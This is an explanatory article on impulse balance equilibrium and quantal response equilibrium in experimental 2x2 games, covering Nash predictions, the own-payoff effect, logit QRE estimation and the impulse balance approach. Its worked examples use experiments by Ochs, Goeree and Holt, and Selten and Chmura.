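# Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Quantal Response Equilibrium in Experimental 2x2 Games

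## Two-by-two games with only a mixed equilibrium, and where Nash predictions fail

Quantal response equilibrium and impulse balance equilibrium are concepts in behavioural game theory that predict how often people will choose each option when they play a simple strategic game repeatedly. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. It assumes that players respond to each other's behaviour with some noise. Reinhard Selten proposed impulse balance equilibrium and tested it with Thorsten Chmura. It assumes that a player's regrets over forgone payoffs create equally strong impulses to switch strategies in either direction. Economists have compared the two concepts mainly on games with two players and two strategies each, where Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction, often fails to match what people do.

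### Payoffs, notation and the Nash formulas

In a 2x2 game, player 1 chooses between two rows of a payoff table, Up and Down, and player 2 chooses between two columns, Left and Right. Neither knows the other's choice. The cell where the chosen row and column meet shows each player's payoff. A player who always picks the same option uses a pure strategy, while a player who chooses randomly with fixed probabilities uses a mixed strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could earn more on average by changing only their own strategy.

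Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, give the penalty kick in football as an example. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive to the other side, so after any kick one of them would rather have done something else. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. A 2x2 game is completely mixed when its only Nash equilibrium gives every strategy positive probability.

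Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, describe such games with four payoff differences, all of them positive:

- c_L is what player 1 gains by playing Up rather than Down when player 2 plays Left.
- c_R is what player 1 gains by playing Down rather than Up when player 2 plays Right.
- d_U is what player 2 gains by playing Right rather than Left when player 1 plays Up.
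- d_D is what player 2 gains by playing Left rather than Right when player 1 plays Down.

Because all four are positive, the best replies form a cycle, and no cell is a pure-strategy equilibrium. From Up and Left, player 2 prefers to switch to Right. Player 1 then prefers Down, player 2 then prefers Left, and player 1 then prefers Up again. In some games the cycle runs in the opposite direction, but swapping the two rows gives them this form, so the notation covers every completely mixed 2x2 game.

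The running example is game 3 from Selten and Chmura's experiment. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Game 3 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 6 | 0, 14 |
| **Down** | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |

Here c_L = 8 − 7 = 1 and c_R = 10 − 0 = 10, while d_U = 14 − 6 = 8 and d_D = 7 − 4 = 3. Player 1 has much more at stake when player 2 goes Right than when player 2 goes Left.

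Write p_U for the probability that player 1 chooses Up and q_L for the probability that player 2 chooses Left. Every prediction for a 2x2 game is then a pair (p_U, q_L). To find the Nash equilibrium, take player 1's side first. With probability q_L player 2 goes Left and Up is better by c_L; with probability 1 − q_L player 2 goes Right and Up is worse by c_R. The expected advantage of Up over Down is therefore

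q_L · c_L − (1 − q_L) · c_R.

If this is above zero, player 1 should always play Up, and if it is below zero, always Down. Player 1 is willing to randomise only when it is exactly zero, which gives

q_L = c_R / (c_L + c_R).

Player 2's expected advantage from Left over Right is (1 − p_U) · d_D − p_U · d_U, and setting this to zero gives

p_U = d_D / (d_U + d_D).

In game 3 the formulas yield p_U = 3/11 and q_L = 10/11, or (0.273, 0.909). As a check, Up and Down both earn player 1 an average of 80/11, about 7.27, when player 2 plays Left with probability 10/11. Left and Right both earn player 2 an average of 74/11, about 6.73, when player 1 plays Up with probability 3/11.

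In these formulas, player 1's probability p_U depends only on player 2's payoff differences, and player 2's probability q_L depends only on player 1's. Suppose that player 1's payoff from Up and Left rises from 8 to 12. In the Nash equilibrium p_U stays at 0.273, although most people would expect player 1 to choose Up more often now that it is more attractive. It stays the same because player 1's mix must keep player 2 indifferent, and player 2's payoffs have not changed. Only player 2 adjusts, and the probability of Left drops from 0.909 to 10/15, or 0.667. This reasoning is sound for the equilibrium, but it is a strong and easily testable claim about how people behave.

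### The own-payoff effect

The usual test is to change one of a player's payoffs, keep the other player's payoffs fixed, and see whether the first player's choices change. *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (Ochs, 1995) reports an early version with three games, in which X was 1, 4 or 9. Player 1 earned X for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 earned 1 when player 1 earned nothing, and nothing otherwise. Player 2's payoffs are the same in all three games, so d_U and d_D are both 1 and the Nash prediction for p_U is 0.5 throughout. The prediction for q_L is 1/(X + 1), which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 across the three games.

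As Goeree and colleagues describe the design, sixteen people took part in each game, kept one role throughout, and met randomly changing opponents for between 56 and 64 rounds. Participants stated how many times in the next ten rounds they wanted to play each action, so anyone who wanted to mix could ask to do so. With X at 1, both populations split about evenly between their two actions. As X rose, player 1 chose Up more often, although the Nash probability did not change. This tendency to choose a strategy more often when one's own payoff from it rises is called the own-payoff effect. The shift was moderate. For an asymmetric version of the game, *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) puts the frequency of the high-payoff action at about 63 percent, compared with the predicted 50.

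It is much larger when people play only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students at the University of Virginia play one-shot matching pennies games, 25 in each role. The students had already played a different game for ten rounds, so they were used to making strategic choices for money in a laboratory. In the symmetric game, player 1 earned 80 cents and player 2 earned 40 cents if they chose Up and Left or Down and Right, and the payoffs were reversed otherwise. Goeree and Holt then changed only player 1's payoff for Up and Left, first to 320 cents and then to 44.

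| Player 1's payoff for Up and Left | Nash p_U | Observed p_U | Nash q_L | Observed q_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 320 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.909 | 0.80 |

When the payoff was 320, all but one of the 25 people in the role of player 1 chose Up, and when it was 44, all but two chose Down. Goeree and Holt conclude that the mixed Nash prediction works here "only by coincidence", when the payoffs happen to be symmetric. The symmetric game is a weak test because, as Selten and Chmura observe, any reasonable theory predicts equal probabilities when the equilibrium is at (0.5, 0.5).

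Player 2's frequencies are closer to the Nash prediction, with 16 percent choosing Left in the second game against a predicted 12.5. But this is weaker evidence for Nash than it seems, because player 2 randomises in equilibrium only if Left and Right earn the same, and in this experiment they did not. Against opponents who chose Up 96 percent of the time, Right earned about 78 cents on average and Left about 42. Player 2 had apparently guessed what player 1 would do and mostly replied sensibly. Player 1 apparently did the same, since 16 percent of opponents chose Left, which made Up worth about 85 cents on average and Down about 74.

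Attitudes to risk do not change the Nash prediction that player 1 plays Up half the time. Player 2 can receive only two amounts in these games, 40 or 80, and however player 2 values each amount, the two options are equally good only when player 1 plays Up half the time. Goeree and Holt make this point for their own games, and it also applies to the games of Ochs, where player 2 receives either 0 or 1. Ochs had also tried to remove the issue by paying in lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory makes people indifferent to risk, but Goeree and colleagues still found signs of risk aversion in the data. Risk aversion may well affect the size of the own-payoff effect, but not player 1's Nash equilibrium probability.

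Choices in one-shot games may reflect confusion or lack of practice. The choices in the second game are unlikely to last, because if everyone in the role of player 2 noticed that opponents nearly always play Up and switched to Right, player 1 would earn 80 from Down and only 40 from Up. Practice reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. Goeree and Holt mention ten-round versions of their games with similar but less dramatic results, and in the experiment by Ochs, player 1 still chose Up well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

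*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports an exception to this pattern. Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing played Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games for 50 rounds each with random rematching. In the game with the payoff of 320, player 1's average was within about three percentage points of the Nash value, and the difference was not statistically significant. Player 2 was further from Nash, choosing Right 71 percent of the time in one session where Nash predicts 87.5 percent, though that frequency rose over the rounds. The paper suggests that people from collectivist cultures may find it easier to take an opponent's point of view, but this is a conjecture because the study had no comparison group outside China. Its main test also treats participants as independent observations, although those in the same session played against one another and influenced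 one another's choices. Given how many other experiments find the effect, this result justifies only some caution about how universal it is.

In Game 3, as in most of the games, both players departed from the Nash prediction toward the choice that avoids their larger possible loss. When Selten and Chmura ran the game in Bonn, player 1 chose Up less than 20 percent of the time, below the Nash value of 27.3 percent, and player 2 chose Left 79 percent of the time, below the Nash value of 90.9 percent. Player 1 loses ten points by wrongly choosing Up and one by wrongly choosing Down, while player 2 loses eight points by wrongly choosing Left and three by wrongly choosing Right.

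### Stationary concepts and populations

If Nash equilibrium errs in a systematic direction, another rule might predict behaviour better. A stationary concept is a rule that takes the payoff table of a game and returns the long-run choice frequencies, without modelling how players reach them. Nash equilibrium is a stationary concept when used to predict behaviour rather than to advise a rational person who plays once. Quantal response equilibrium and impulse balance equilibrium are also stationary concepts. Each of the three predicts a pair (p_U, q_L) for game 3, and an experiment can measure how far that prediction is from the observed frequencies.

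Selten and Chmura expect people to learn in complicated ways that differ from person to person, but they think the overall frequencies may still be predictable. They do not assume that any individual keeps to one mixed strategy for a whole session, or that everyone in the same role behaves alike. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, presume that such learning leads to stationary behaviour, and stress that this need not be the Nash equilibrium. The trouble with modelling the learning directly, in Selten and Chmura's view, is that learning models contain many details that can affect the outcome, and that one may need a huge number of computer simulations to find out what happens when a payoff changes. With a stationary concept, a theorist can often answer the same question mathematically.

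Testing a prediction about long-run frequencies requires repeated play, but two people who keep meeting can reward, punish and teach each other. John Nash raised this objection in the early 1950s to an experiment in which one pair played the same game a hundred times. Goeree and Holt recount his reply that the pair had really played "one large multi-move game". We can learn little about that larger game from the equilibrium of a single round.

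Random rematching is the usual remedy. In Selten and Chmura's experiment, four people playing as player 1 and four as player 2 formed a closed group, and the computer drew new pairs within it in each of 200 rounds. Participants could not identify their current opponent, so they had little reason to try to build a reputation with that person. According to a Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings summary of a lecture by Selten, this design mirrors the behaviour of populations, unlike experiments with fixed pairs. Since members of a group affect only each other, each group of eight counts as one independent observation. Using eight participants per observation is expensive, but it avoids the statistical problem in the Tsinghua study.

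The way players are matched can affect how well Nash equilibrium predicts their behaviour. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, compared random pairing with a procedure in which each player faces the average choice of the whole opposing population. Nash mixes predicted behaviour relatively well under the averaging procedure. A plausible reason is that averaging removes the randomness of being paired with a single opponent, so players can see more clearly which option earns more. Findings about how well any stationary concept predicts behaviour therefore apply, strictly, only to the kind of matching that produced the data.

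Even with changing opponents, people may try to cooperate if there is something to gain. There is nothing to gain in a constant-sum game such as Game 3, where the two payoffs add up to 14 in every cell. The asymmetric games of Ochs and of Goeree and Holt are not constant-sum. When player 1's payoff for Up and Left is 320, the players together earn 360 cents in that cell and only 120 in each of the others, so player 2 could help player 1 a great deal by giving up 40 cents. Attempts to cooperate are therefore a possible rival explanation for some of the behaviour in such games. After Selten and Chmura ran a pilot experiment with a game similar to the one Ochs used, participants often wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to cooperate. Even if these attempts failed, they may have changed how often each strategy was chosen. Selten and Chmura therefore used mostly constant-sum games in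 the main experiment and added others for contrast.

Nash equilibrium might be expected to predict best in constant-sum games, and Ken Binmore, Joe Swierzbinski and Chris Proulx argued in 2001 that it predicts reasonably well there. Selten and Chmura reply that it is hard to judge whether a theory predicts "reasonably well" without comparing it to others, and that the test is whether another stationary concept fits the same data more closely.

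## How quantal response equilibrium predicts play

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always, and allow for their opponents doing the same. The probability of choosing a strategy changes gradually with its payoff, whereas in a Nash equilibrium players never choose a strategy that earns less than the best one, whether the difference is one cent or ten dollars.

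### From payoff errors to the logit formula

The gradual rule comes from psychology. People judging which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but do little better than guess when it is tiny. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) explain in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that one can model this by supposing that people compare the true intensities plus some random error. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of brightness. Player 1 adds a random error to the expected payoff of each strategy and picks the strategy with the higher total. Player 1 therefore picks Up when its expected payoff exceeds Down's by more than the error for Down minus the error for Up, so a bigger advantage makes Up more likely.

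Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention two economic interpretations of the errors. Players may miscalculate their expected payoffs, or they may care about something that the payoff table leaves out, in which case their choices need not be mistakes.

To get numbers, one has to choose a distribution for the errors. Most applications take them to be independent draws from a single extreme-value distribution, because this leads to a simple formula. If A is the expected advantage of Up over Down, player 1 chooses Up with probability

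1 / (1 + exp(−λA)).

This is the logit response. The precision parameter λ (lambda) is larger when the errors are smaller. With λ = 1, player 1 chooses Up 73 percent of the time when Up has an advantage of one point, and 88 percent of the time when the advantage is two points. With λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and players choose each action with probability one half. As λ goes to infinity, the response approaches an exact best reply.

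The advantage A depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is responding in the same noisy way. For a completely mixed 2x2 game, a logit QRE is a pair (p_U, q_L) that satisfies two equations at once:

p_U = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[q_L · c_L − (1 − q_L) · c_R]))

q_L = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[(1 − p_U) · d_D − p_U · d_U]))

The terms in square brackets are the same expected advantages that the Nash calculation sets to zero. Quantal response equilibrium is still an equilibrium concept because each player's beliefs about the other match the other's actual frequencies. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, contrast it with cognitive hierarchy models, in which players respond perfectly to wrong beliefs.

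### Why there is exactly one prediction

The first equation describes a rising curve. As player 2 chooses Left more often, Up does better and player 1 chooses it more often. The second equation describes a falling curve, because Left does worse as player 1 chooses Up more often. The two curves can therefore meet at most once.

The two curves must meet once. For any trial value of p_U, the falling curve gives player 2's reply, and the rising curve gives player 1's reply to that. Player 1's reply is above 0 when the trial value is 0 and below 1 when the trial value is 1, because the logit formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. As the trial value rises from 0 to 1, player 1's reply falls smoothly, so the two are equal at exactly one point, which is the QRE.

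### Game 3 worked through

In game 3, c_L = 1, c_R = 10, d_U = 8 and d_D = 3. The expected advantage of Up is 11q_L − 10 and the expected advantage of Left is 3 − 11p_U, so the equations become

p_U = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(11q_L − 10))) and q_L = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3 − 11p_U))).

These equations have no algebraic solution for general λ, and repeatedly substituting each reply into the other equation can fail to converge. Starting from p_U = 0.5 with λ = 1, for example, p_U goes to almost 0, then to 0.62, then back to almost 0, and never settles. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) warns against such repeated substitution. A safer method is to compare a trial value of p_U with player 1's reply. Because there is only one crossing, the trial value is too low if the reply is higher and too high if the reply is lower.

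| Trial p_U | Player 2's reply, q_L | Player 1's reply, p_U | Trial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.870 | 0.394 | too low |
| 0.200 | 0.690 | 0.082 | too high |
| 0.150 | 0.794 | 0.220 | too low |
| 0.170 | 0.756 | 0.156 | too high |
| 0.160 | 0.776 | 0.187 | too low |
| 0.1666 | 0.763 | 0.167 | correct |

For λ = 1 the prediction is therefore (0.167, 0.763). The same procedure with other values of λ traces a path from random choice to the Nash equilibrium.

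| λ | p_U | q_L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.382 | 0.470 |
| 0.218 | 0.273 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.629 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.881 |
| 8.84 | 0.250 | 0.898 |
| infinity | 0.273 | 0.909 |

The path is curved. When both players choose almost at random, player 1 goes Up often enough to make Right the better strategy for player 2, so q_L first dips below one half. Player 1 can lose ten points by wrongly choosing Up, so p_U soon falls. Once it drops below 0.273, Left becomes the better strategy for player 2, and q_L climbs. But p_U overshoots the Nash value and returns to it only as λ grows large, because player 2 still goes Right by mistake fairly often, which makes Up a poor choice.

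In the Bonn experiment, player 1 chose Up less than 20 percent of the time and player 2 chose Left 79 percent of the time. With λ near 1, QRE predicts both frequencies to within a few percentage points, and both predictions are on the correct side of Nash. Selten and Chmura used a λ of 8.84, their estimate for all twelve of their games combined, which gives a prediction close to Nash. Economists corrected that estimate in 2011, but the difference between these predictions shows how much a test of QRE depends on λ.

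### How the own-payoff effect arises

Suppose again that player 1's payoff for Up and Left rises from 8 to 12, so that c_L is 5 instead of 1. In the QRE with λ = 1, player 1's advantage from Up becomes 15q_L − 10, so player 1 chooses Up more often at every value of q_L. Player 2's curve stays the same, so the crossing point moves along it to (0.240, 0.590), where player 1 chooses Up more often and player 2 chooses Left less often than before.

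Player 2's adjustment offsets most of the initial pull toward Up. If player 2 kept going Left 76.3 percent of the time, player 1 would choose Up 81 percent of the time. But player 2 responds by going Left less often, which makes Up less attractive, and p_U settles at 0.240. This adjustment cancels the pull completely in a Nash equilibrium, but it can't in a QRE, because player 2 goes Left less often only if Left has become less attractive, and that happens only if player 1 chooses Up more often. Selten and Chmura prove that in the logit QRE of any completely mixed 2x2 game, raising any of a player's payoffs always makes that player choose the corresponding strategy more often, and λ affects only the size of the increase.

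### Estimating lambda

Nothing in the theory fixes λ, so researchers estimate it from the choices they want to explain. McKelvey and Palfrey used maximum likelihood, which picks the λ under which the observed choices would have been most probable. Let f_U and f_L be the observed frequencies of Up and Left. For a 2x2 game with equal numbers of choices in the two roles, one moves along the path of predictions and looks for the point with the highest value of

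f_U · ln p_U + (1 − f_U) · ln(1 − p_U) + f_L · ln q_L + (1 − f_L) · ln(1 − q_L).

Selten and Chmura instead used least squares, choosing the λ that minimises the sum of squared distances between predicted and observed frequencies across their twelve games. The two methods can give different values of λ because they weight errors differently. Under least squares, predicting 1 percent when the true frequency is 5 percent is as bad as predicting 46 percent when it is 50. Under maximum likelihood, the first error lowers the log-likelihood about thirteen times as much as the second.

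The data sets that McKelvey and Palfrey refitted include one from Ochs, which contains the game in which player 1 earns 4 for Up and Left. That game's Nash equilibrium is (0.5, 0.2). Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's calculation and obtained the same estimates.

| Rounds | Observed (p_U, q_L) | Fitted QRE | Estimated λ |
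|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | (0.527, 0.366) | (0.615, 0.383) | 1.86 |
| 17–32 | (0.573, 0.393) | (0.610, 0.405) | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | (0.610, 0.302) | (0.614, 0.301) | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | (0.455, 0.285) | (0.500, 0.200) | infinity |

In rounds 33 to 48 the fit is nearly perfect, and QRE explains both why player 1 favours Up and why player 2 goes Left more often than Nash predicts. But the fitted p_U hardly changes over the first 48 rounds, while the observed frequency rises by eight points, so QRE overstates the own-payoff effect at the start. The infinite estimate of λ at the end is weak evidence that people had learned to play the Nash equilibrium, because it covers only four rounds and the observed frequencies are not especially close to Nash. Every logit QRE of this game with a positive, finite λ has player 1 choosing Up more than half the time, so once the observed frequency fell to 45.5 percent,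 the best fit was at the limit where λ is infinite and QRE coincides with Nash.

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted the model to two constant-sum games with more strategies. According to Turocy, they estimated λ at about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's game with four strategies per player, and at about 0.25 for a game with five strategies that Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel had studied. They converted all payoffs to 1982 cents because λ depends on the unit of payoff. The first estimate is still about five times the second, which makes it hard to regard λ as a fixed trait of human decision making.

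Small samples make λ hard to estimate precisely even when the model is true. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from a QRE of the Ochs game with λ = 1.5. The estimates of λ averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. Part of the difference in estimates between experiments may therefore be due to chance, though this is less likely in experiments with thousands of choices.

Some researchers estimate λ without solving for the equilibrium. They calculate each strategy's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies, treat those payoffs as given, and fit the logit formula to them. This "empirical payoff approach" is much faster in large games, and it gives the same answer as the equilibrium method if the observed frequencies exactly match a QRE. In the simulations, however, its estimates averaged only 1.35. For the last four rounds of the Ochs game, Bland and Turocy found that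 it gives a λ of zero, or pure guessing, where the equilibrium method gives infinity. Both populations chose the better-paying strategy less than half the time in those rounds, so guessing is the closest logit fit when the payoffs are taken as given. The λ reported for a game with a mixed equilibrium can therefore depend on the estimation method.

There is little reason to use the shortcut for 2x2 games. Bland and Turocy fit game 1 of the Bonn experiment, where c_L = 1, c_R = 10, d_U = 10 and d_D = 1. The observed frequencies were (0.079, 0.690) and the Nash equilibrium is (0.091, 0.909). The equilibrium method gives λ = 1.23, at which QRE predicts about (0.038, 0.671). QRE is far better than Nash on player 2's behaviour, where Nash is off by 22 percentage points. It is slightly worse on player 1's behaviour, because it predicts that player 1 chooses Up even less often than people did.

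### The objection that QRE can fit anything

Haile and colleagues proved that the general form of QRE can reproduce any set of choice frequencies in any game, as long as every strategy has positive probability. A good fit from this form is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The general form requires the errors to average zero, but it does not require the errors for a player's different strategies to be independent or to follow the same distribution. Dropping either of these last two requirements is enough to let QRE fit any such frequencies.

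Game 3 can illustrate the proof with an absurd pair of frequencies, (0.9, 0.9), where player 1 chooses Up and player 2 chooses Left 90 percent of the time. When player 1 chooses Up that often, Left earns player 2 an average of 6.9 points less than Right. Suppose player 2's error for Right is always zero, and the error for Left is +7 with probability 0.9 and −63 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, but nine times in ten the error makes Left look slightly better than Right, so player 2 chooses Left 90 percent of the time. For player 1, Up is worse than Down by only 0.1 points, so an error for Up of +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1 is enough to make player 1 choose Up 90 percent of the time. With these errors, (0.9, 0.9) is a quantal response equilibrium of game 3.

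The other method gives the two errors the same distribution but makes one depend on the other. Suppose both are uniformly distributed over the same range, and the worse strategy's error always equals the better strategy's error plus a fixed amount, with values past the top of the range wrapping around to the bottom. The worse strategy then has the larger error most of the time, and widening the range brings that frequency arbitrarily close to 100%.

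Nobody has proposed such errors as a description of real people. Haile and colleagues argue that if the general theory is compatible with every outcome, a close fit in one game supports only the extra assumptions that made a misfit possible, so researchers should find out how much those assumptions exclude. They do not say that QRE is false. The assumptions of logit QRE with one λ exclude a great deal, because the predictions for an asymmetric 2x2 game lie on a single curve in the square of possible outcomes.

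Ten years later, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, called the critique "irrelevant" because virtually all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. This is a fair description of practice and answers the charge that published fits are uninformative, but it does not settle how strict the tests have been. Haile and colleagues observed that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each treatment of an experiment, whereas the 2018 paper describes using the same model for all treatments as the norm. The difference matters because, if λ can change whenever the payoffs change, the model gives no firm prediction of how a payoff change will affect play.

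Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the distribution of errors fixed. With two strategies, if a player's expected advantage from Up is larger in one game than in another, the player must choose Up at least as often in the first game. The expected advantage is calculated from what opponents actually did, and the test requires neither the logit formula nor an estimate of λ.

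### What regular QRE allows

Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper in response to an early draft of the objection. Rather than restrict the errors, they restricted the way players respond to expected payoffs. A response rule is regular if it meets four conditions:

- Interiority: every strategy has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
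- Responsiveness: a strategy becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Monotonicity: a strategy with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

In a regular QRE, every player follows such a rule. Logit is one of many such rules. The argument about rising and falling curves does not depend on the logit formula, so each regular rule gives a single prediction for a completely mixed 2x2 game. Goeree and colleagues prove that in asymmetric matching pennies this prediction always shows the own-payoff effect. An experiment that found no such effect would therefore count against every regular QRE.

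Monotonicity alone determines which outcomes are possible in a single game. With two strategies, it means that a player chooses a strategy more than half the time only if that strategy pays more. Up pays more than Down when q_L is above its Nash value, and Left pays more than Right when p_U is below its Nash value.

In game 3 these values are 10/11 and 3/11. Player 1 must favour Down, because favouring Up would require q_L above 10/11, but when p_U is above 1/2, Right gives player 2 the higher expected payoff and q_L must be below 1/2. If p_U is below 3/11, player 2 favours Left, and q_L lies between 1/2 and 10/11. If p_U is between 3/11 and 1/2, player 2 favours Right, and q_L is below 1/2. Apart from boundary points, the possible outcomes fill two rectangles that touch at the corner (3/11, 1/2) and together cover 22.5 percent of the square.

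The logit path crosses from one rectangle to the other at that corner, where λ is 0.218. The pair (0.9, 0.9) is in neither rectangle. The behaviour in Bonn falls inside the rectangle next to the Nash equilibrium. For the Ochs game with a payoff of 4, regular QRE requires p_U above 1/2 and q_L between 1/5 and 1/2. The first three blocks of rounds satisfy this, but the last block violates it, so no regular rule, logit or otherwise, would have fitted the four rounds in that block.

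Monotonicity is a mild assumption when there are only two strategies. It holds whenever the two strategies' errors are equally likely to be the larger one, even if one error varies much more. With three or more strategies, it is easier to violate. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the strategy with the lowest expected payoff is chosen most often because its error has a much larger variance.

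Passing the test is only modest evidence, because an outcome lies in the region if each population chooses the higher-paying strategy more often than the other. Goeree and colleagues also show, for matching pennies, that a logit model with a separate λ for each player can fit any point in the region perfectly, since it has two parameters to explain two frequencies. The pair (0.2, 0.8) in game 3, for example, requires a λ of 1.16 for player 1 and 1.73 for player 2.

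### Adding symmetry between the players

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, look for a set of predictions larger than the single curve of logit QRE but smaller than the broad region of regular QRE. They keep the four regularity conditions and add three more: both players follow the same response rule, only payoff differences matter, and the names of the strategies have no effect. The first added condition is natural in a laboratory where the experimenter assigns people to roles at random. It requires both roles to draw on the same mix of people, but individuals can differ in how precise they are.

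In games with two strategies per player, a regular QRE satisfies the symmetry conditions exactly when the player with higher stakes also behaves more extremely. A player's stakes are the size of the difference in expected payoff between the two strategies. A player behaves more extremely the further the frequencies with which they choose the two strategies are from an even split.

At (0.2, 0.8) in game 3, player 1 has 10 − 11 × 0.8 = 1.2 points at stake and player 2 has 3 − 11 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. Both choose their favoured strategy 80 percent of the time. Regular QRE allows this pair, but symmetry rules it out because player 1 has more at stake and still chooses the favoured strategy no more often than player 2. Applying this comparison to every point in the two rectangles shrinks the possible outcomes from 22.5 percent of the square to 10 percent.

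The remaining points form a chain of three pieces, each touching the next at a single point. The logit path runs from (0.5, 0.5) to the Nash equilibrium without leaving the chain, so it must pass through both points where the pieces touch. These two points are exact solutions to equations that otherwise require a computer. One is the corner (3/11, 1/2). The other is (2/11, 9/11), where both players have stakes of exactly one point and choose their favoured strategy 9/11 of the time. The logit formula then gives λ = ln 4.5, or about 1.50.

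Friedman and Mauersberger also compared the symmetric version with data, including the Bonn experiment. The symmetric version performed nearly as well as regular QRE despite allowing far fewer outcomes, except when one role seemed noisier than the other, behaving less extremely despite higher stakes. These differences varied systematically with features of the games, and Friedman and Mauersberger suspect that some decisions are more complex than others. A model in which only payoff differences drive the noise cannot account for such differences in complexity.

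## How impulse balance equilibrium predicts play

Impulse balance equilibrium (IBE) is based on what players regret after a round, while quantal response equilibrium is based on the payoffs they expect. A player who could have earned more with the other strategy receives an impulse toward it. IBE predicts the pair (p_U, q_L) at which each player's average impulses toward the two strategies are equal. IBE developed from an older theory about how people learn from their mistakes.

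### Learning direction theory

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. In every round, two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each and two defectors earned 10 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50. With experience, most pairs cooperated until shortly before the end of a game and then defected, so the main decision was when to defect.

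Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple rule for how players revise their plans for when to defect. A player whose opponent defected before or in the round the player had planned to defect will either plan to defect one round sooner next time or keep the same plan. A player who defected before the opponent will either plan to defect one round later or keep the same plan. Plans moved in the direction the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. The test was fairly lenient, because an unchanged plan always counted as consistent, and when the opponent defected first, the researchers had to infer the player's plan from written comments and stated expectations.

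The general principle became known as learning direction theory. People look back at what would have been better last time, and if they change their behaviour, they tend to change it in that direction. In *Experimental Sealed Bid First Price Auctions with Directly Observed Bid Functions*, Selten and Buchta used it to explain how nine groups of three bidders revised their bids over fifty auctions. They compared the learner to an archer trying to hit a tree trunk, who aims further left after missing to the right, and vice versa.

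The archer has to see on which side the arrow missed and know which way to move the bow. Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001), in *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*, point out that an archer who could see the target only in a mirror might correct in the wrong direction. They also contrast learning direction theory with reinforcement learning, in which people repeat an action more often the more it has earned them. In learning direction theory, the amount earned matters only in comparison with what another action would have earned.

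### From directions to balance

Learning direction theory predicts which way people will change their behaviour but not by how much, so it cannot predict where their behaviour will settle. Selten and colleagues added the assumption that people react more strongly when they have missed a larger payoff. Behaviour should then settle near the point where the average impulses in the two directions are equal. They called this impulse balance theory and tested it on a bidding task in which people persistently lose money.

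The participant bids for a firm without knowing its value to the seller, v, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 99. The firm is worth 1.5v to the participant, and the seller accepts any bid of at least v. A bid of 60 loses money on average, even though the firm is worth about 75 to the participant on average across all values of v. The seller accepts 60 only when v is 60 or less. In those cases v averages about 30, so the firm is worth about 45 to the participant, who loses about 15. The best bid is therefore close to the minimum.

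Experience does not teach people this, because the feedback after each round points both ways. If the seller accepts a bid above v, the participant finds out that a lower bid would have been enough. If the seller refuses, the participant finds out that a higher bid would have earned 0.5v. Selten and colleagues therefore look for the bid at which

expected overpayment + expected loss = expected missed profit.

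The overpayment is the amount by which the bid exceeds v, and the loss is the amount by which it exceeds 1.5v. A bid above 1.5v counts in both terms because people tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains.

The experiment had 54 participants, who each made 100 bids. The lowest possible value was 1 for a third of them, 11 for another third and 21 for the rest.

| Lowest value | Most profitable bids | Balance point | Average bid |
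|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 48 | 44.5 |
| 11 | 21 or 22 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| 21 | 41 or 42 | 65.2 | 64.1 |

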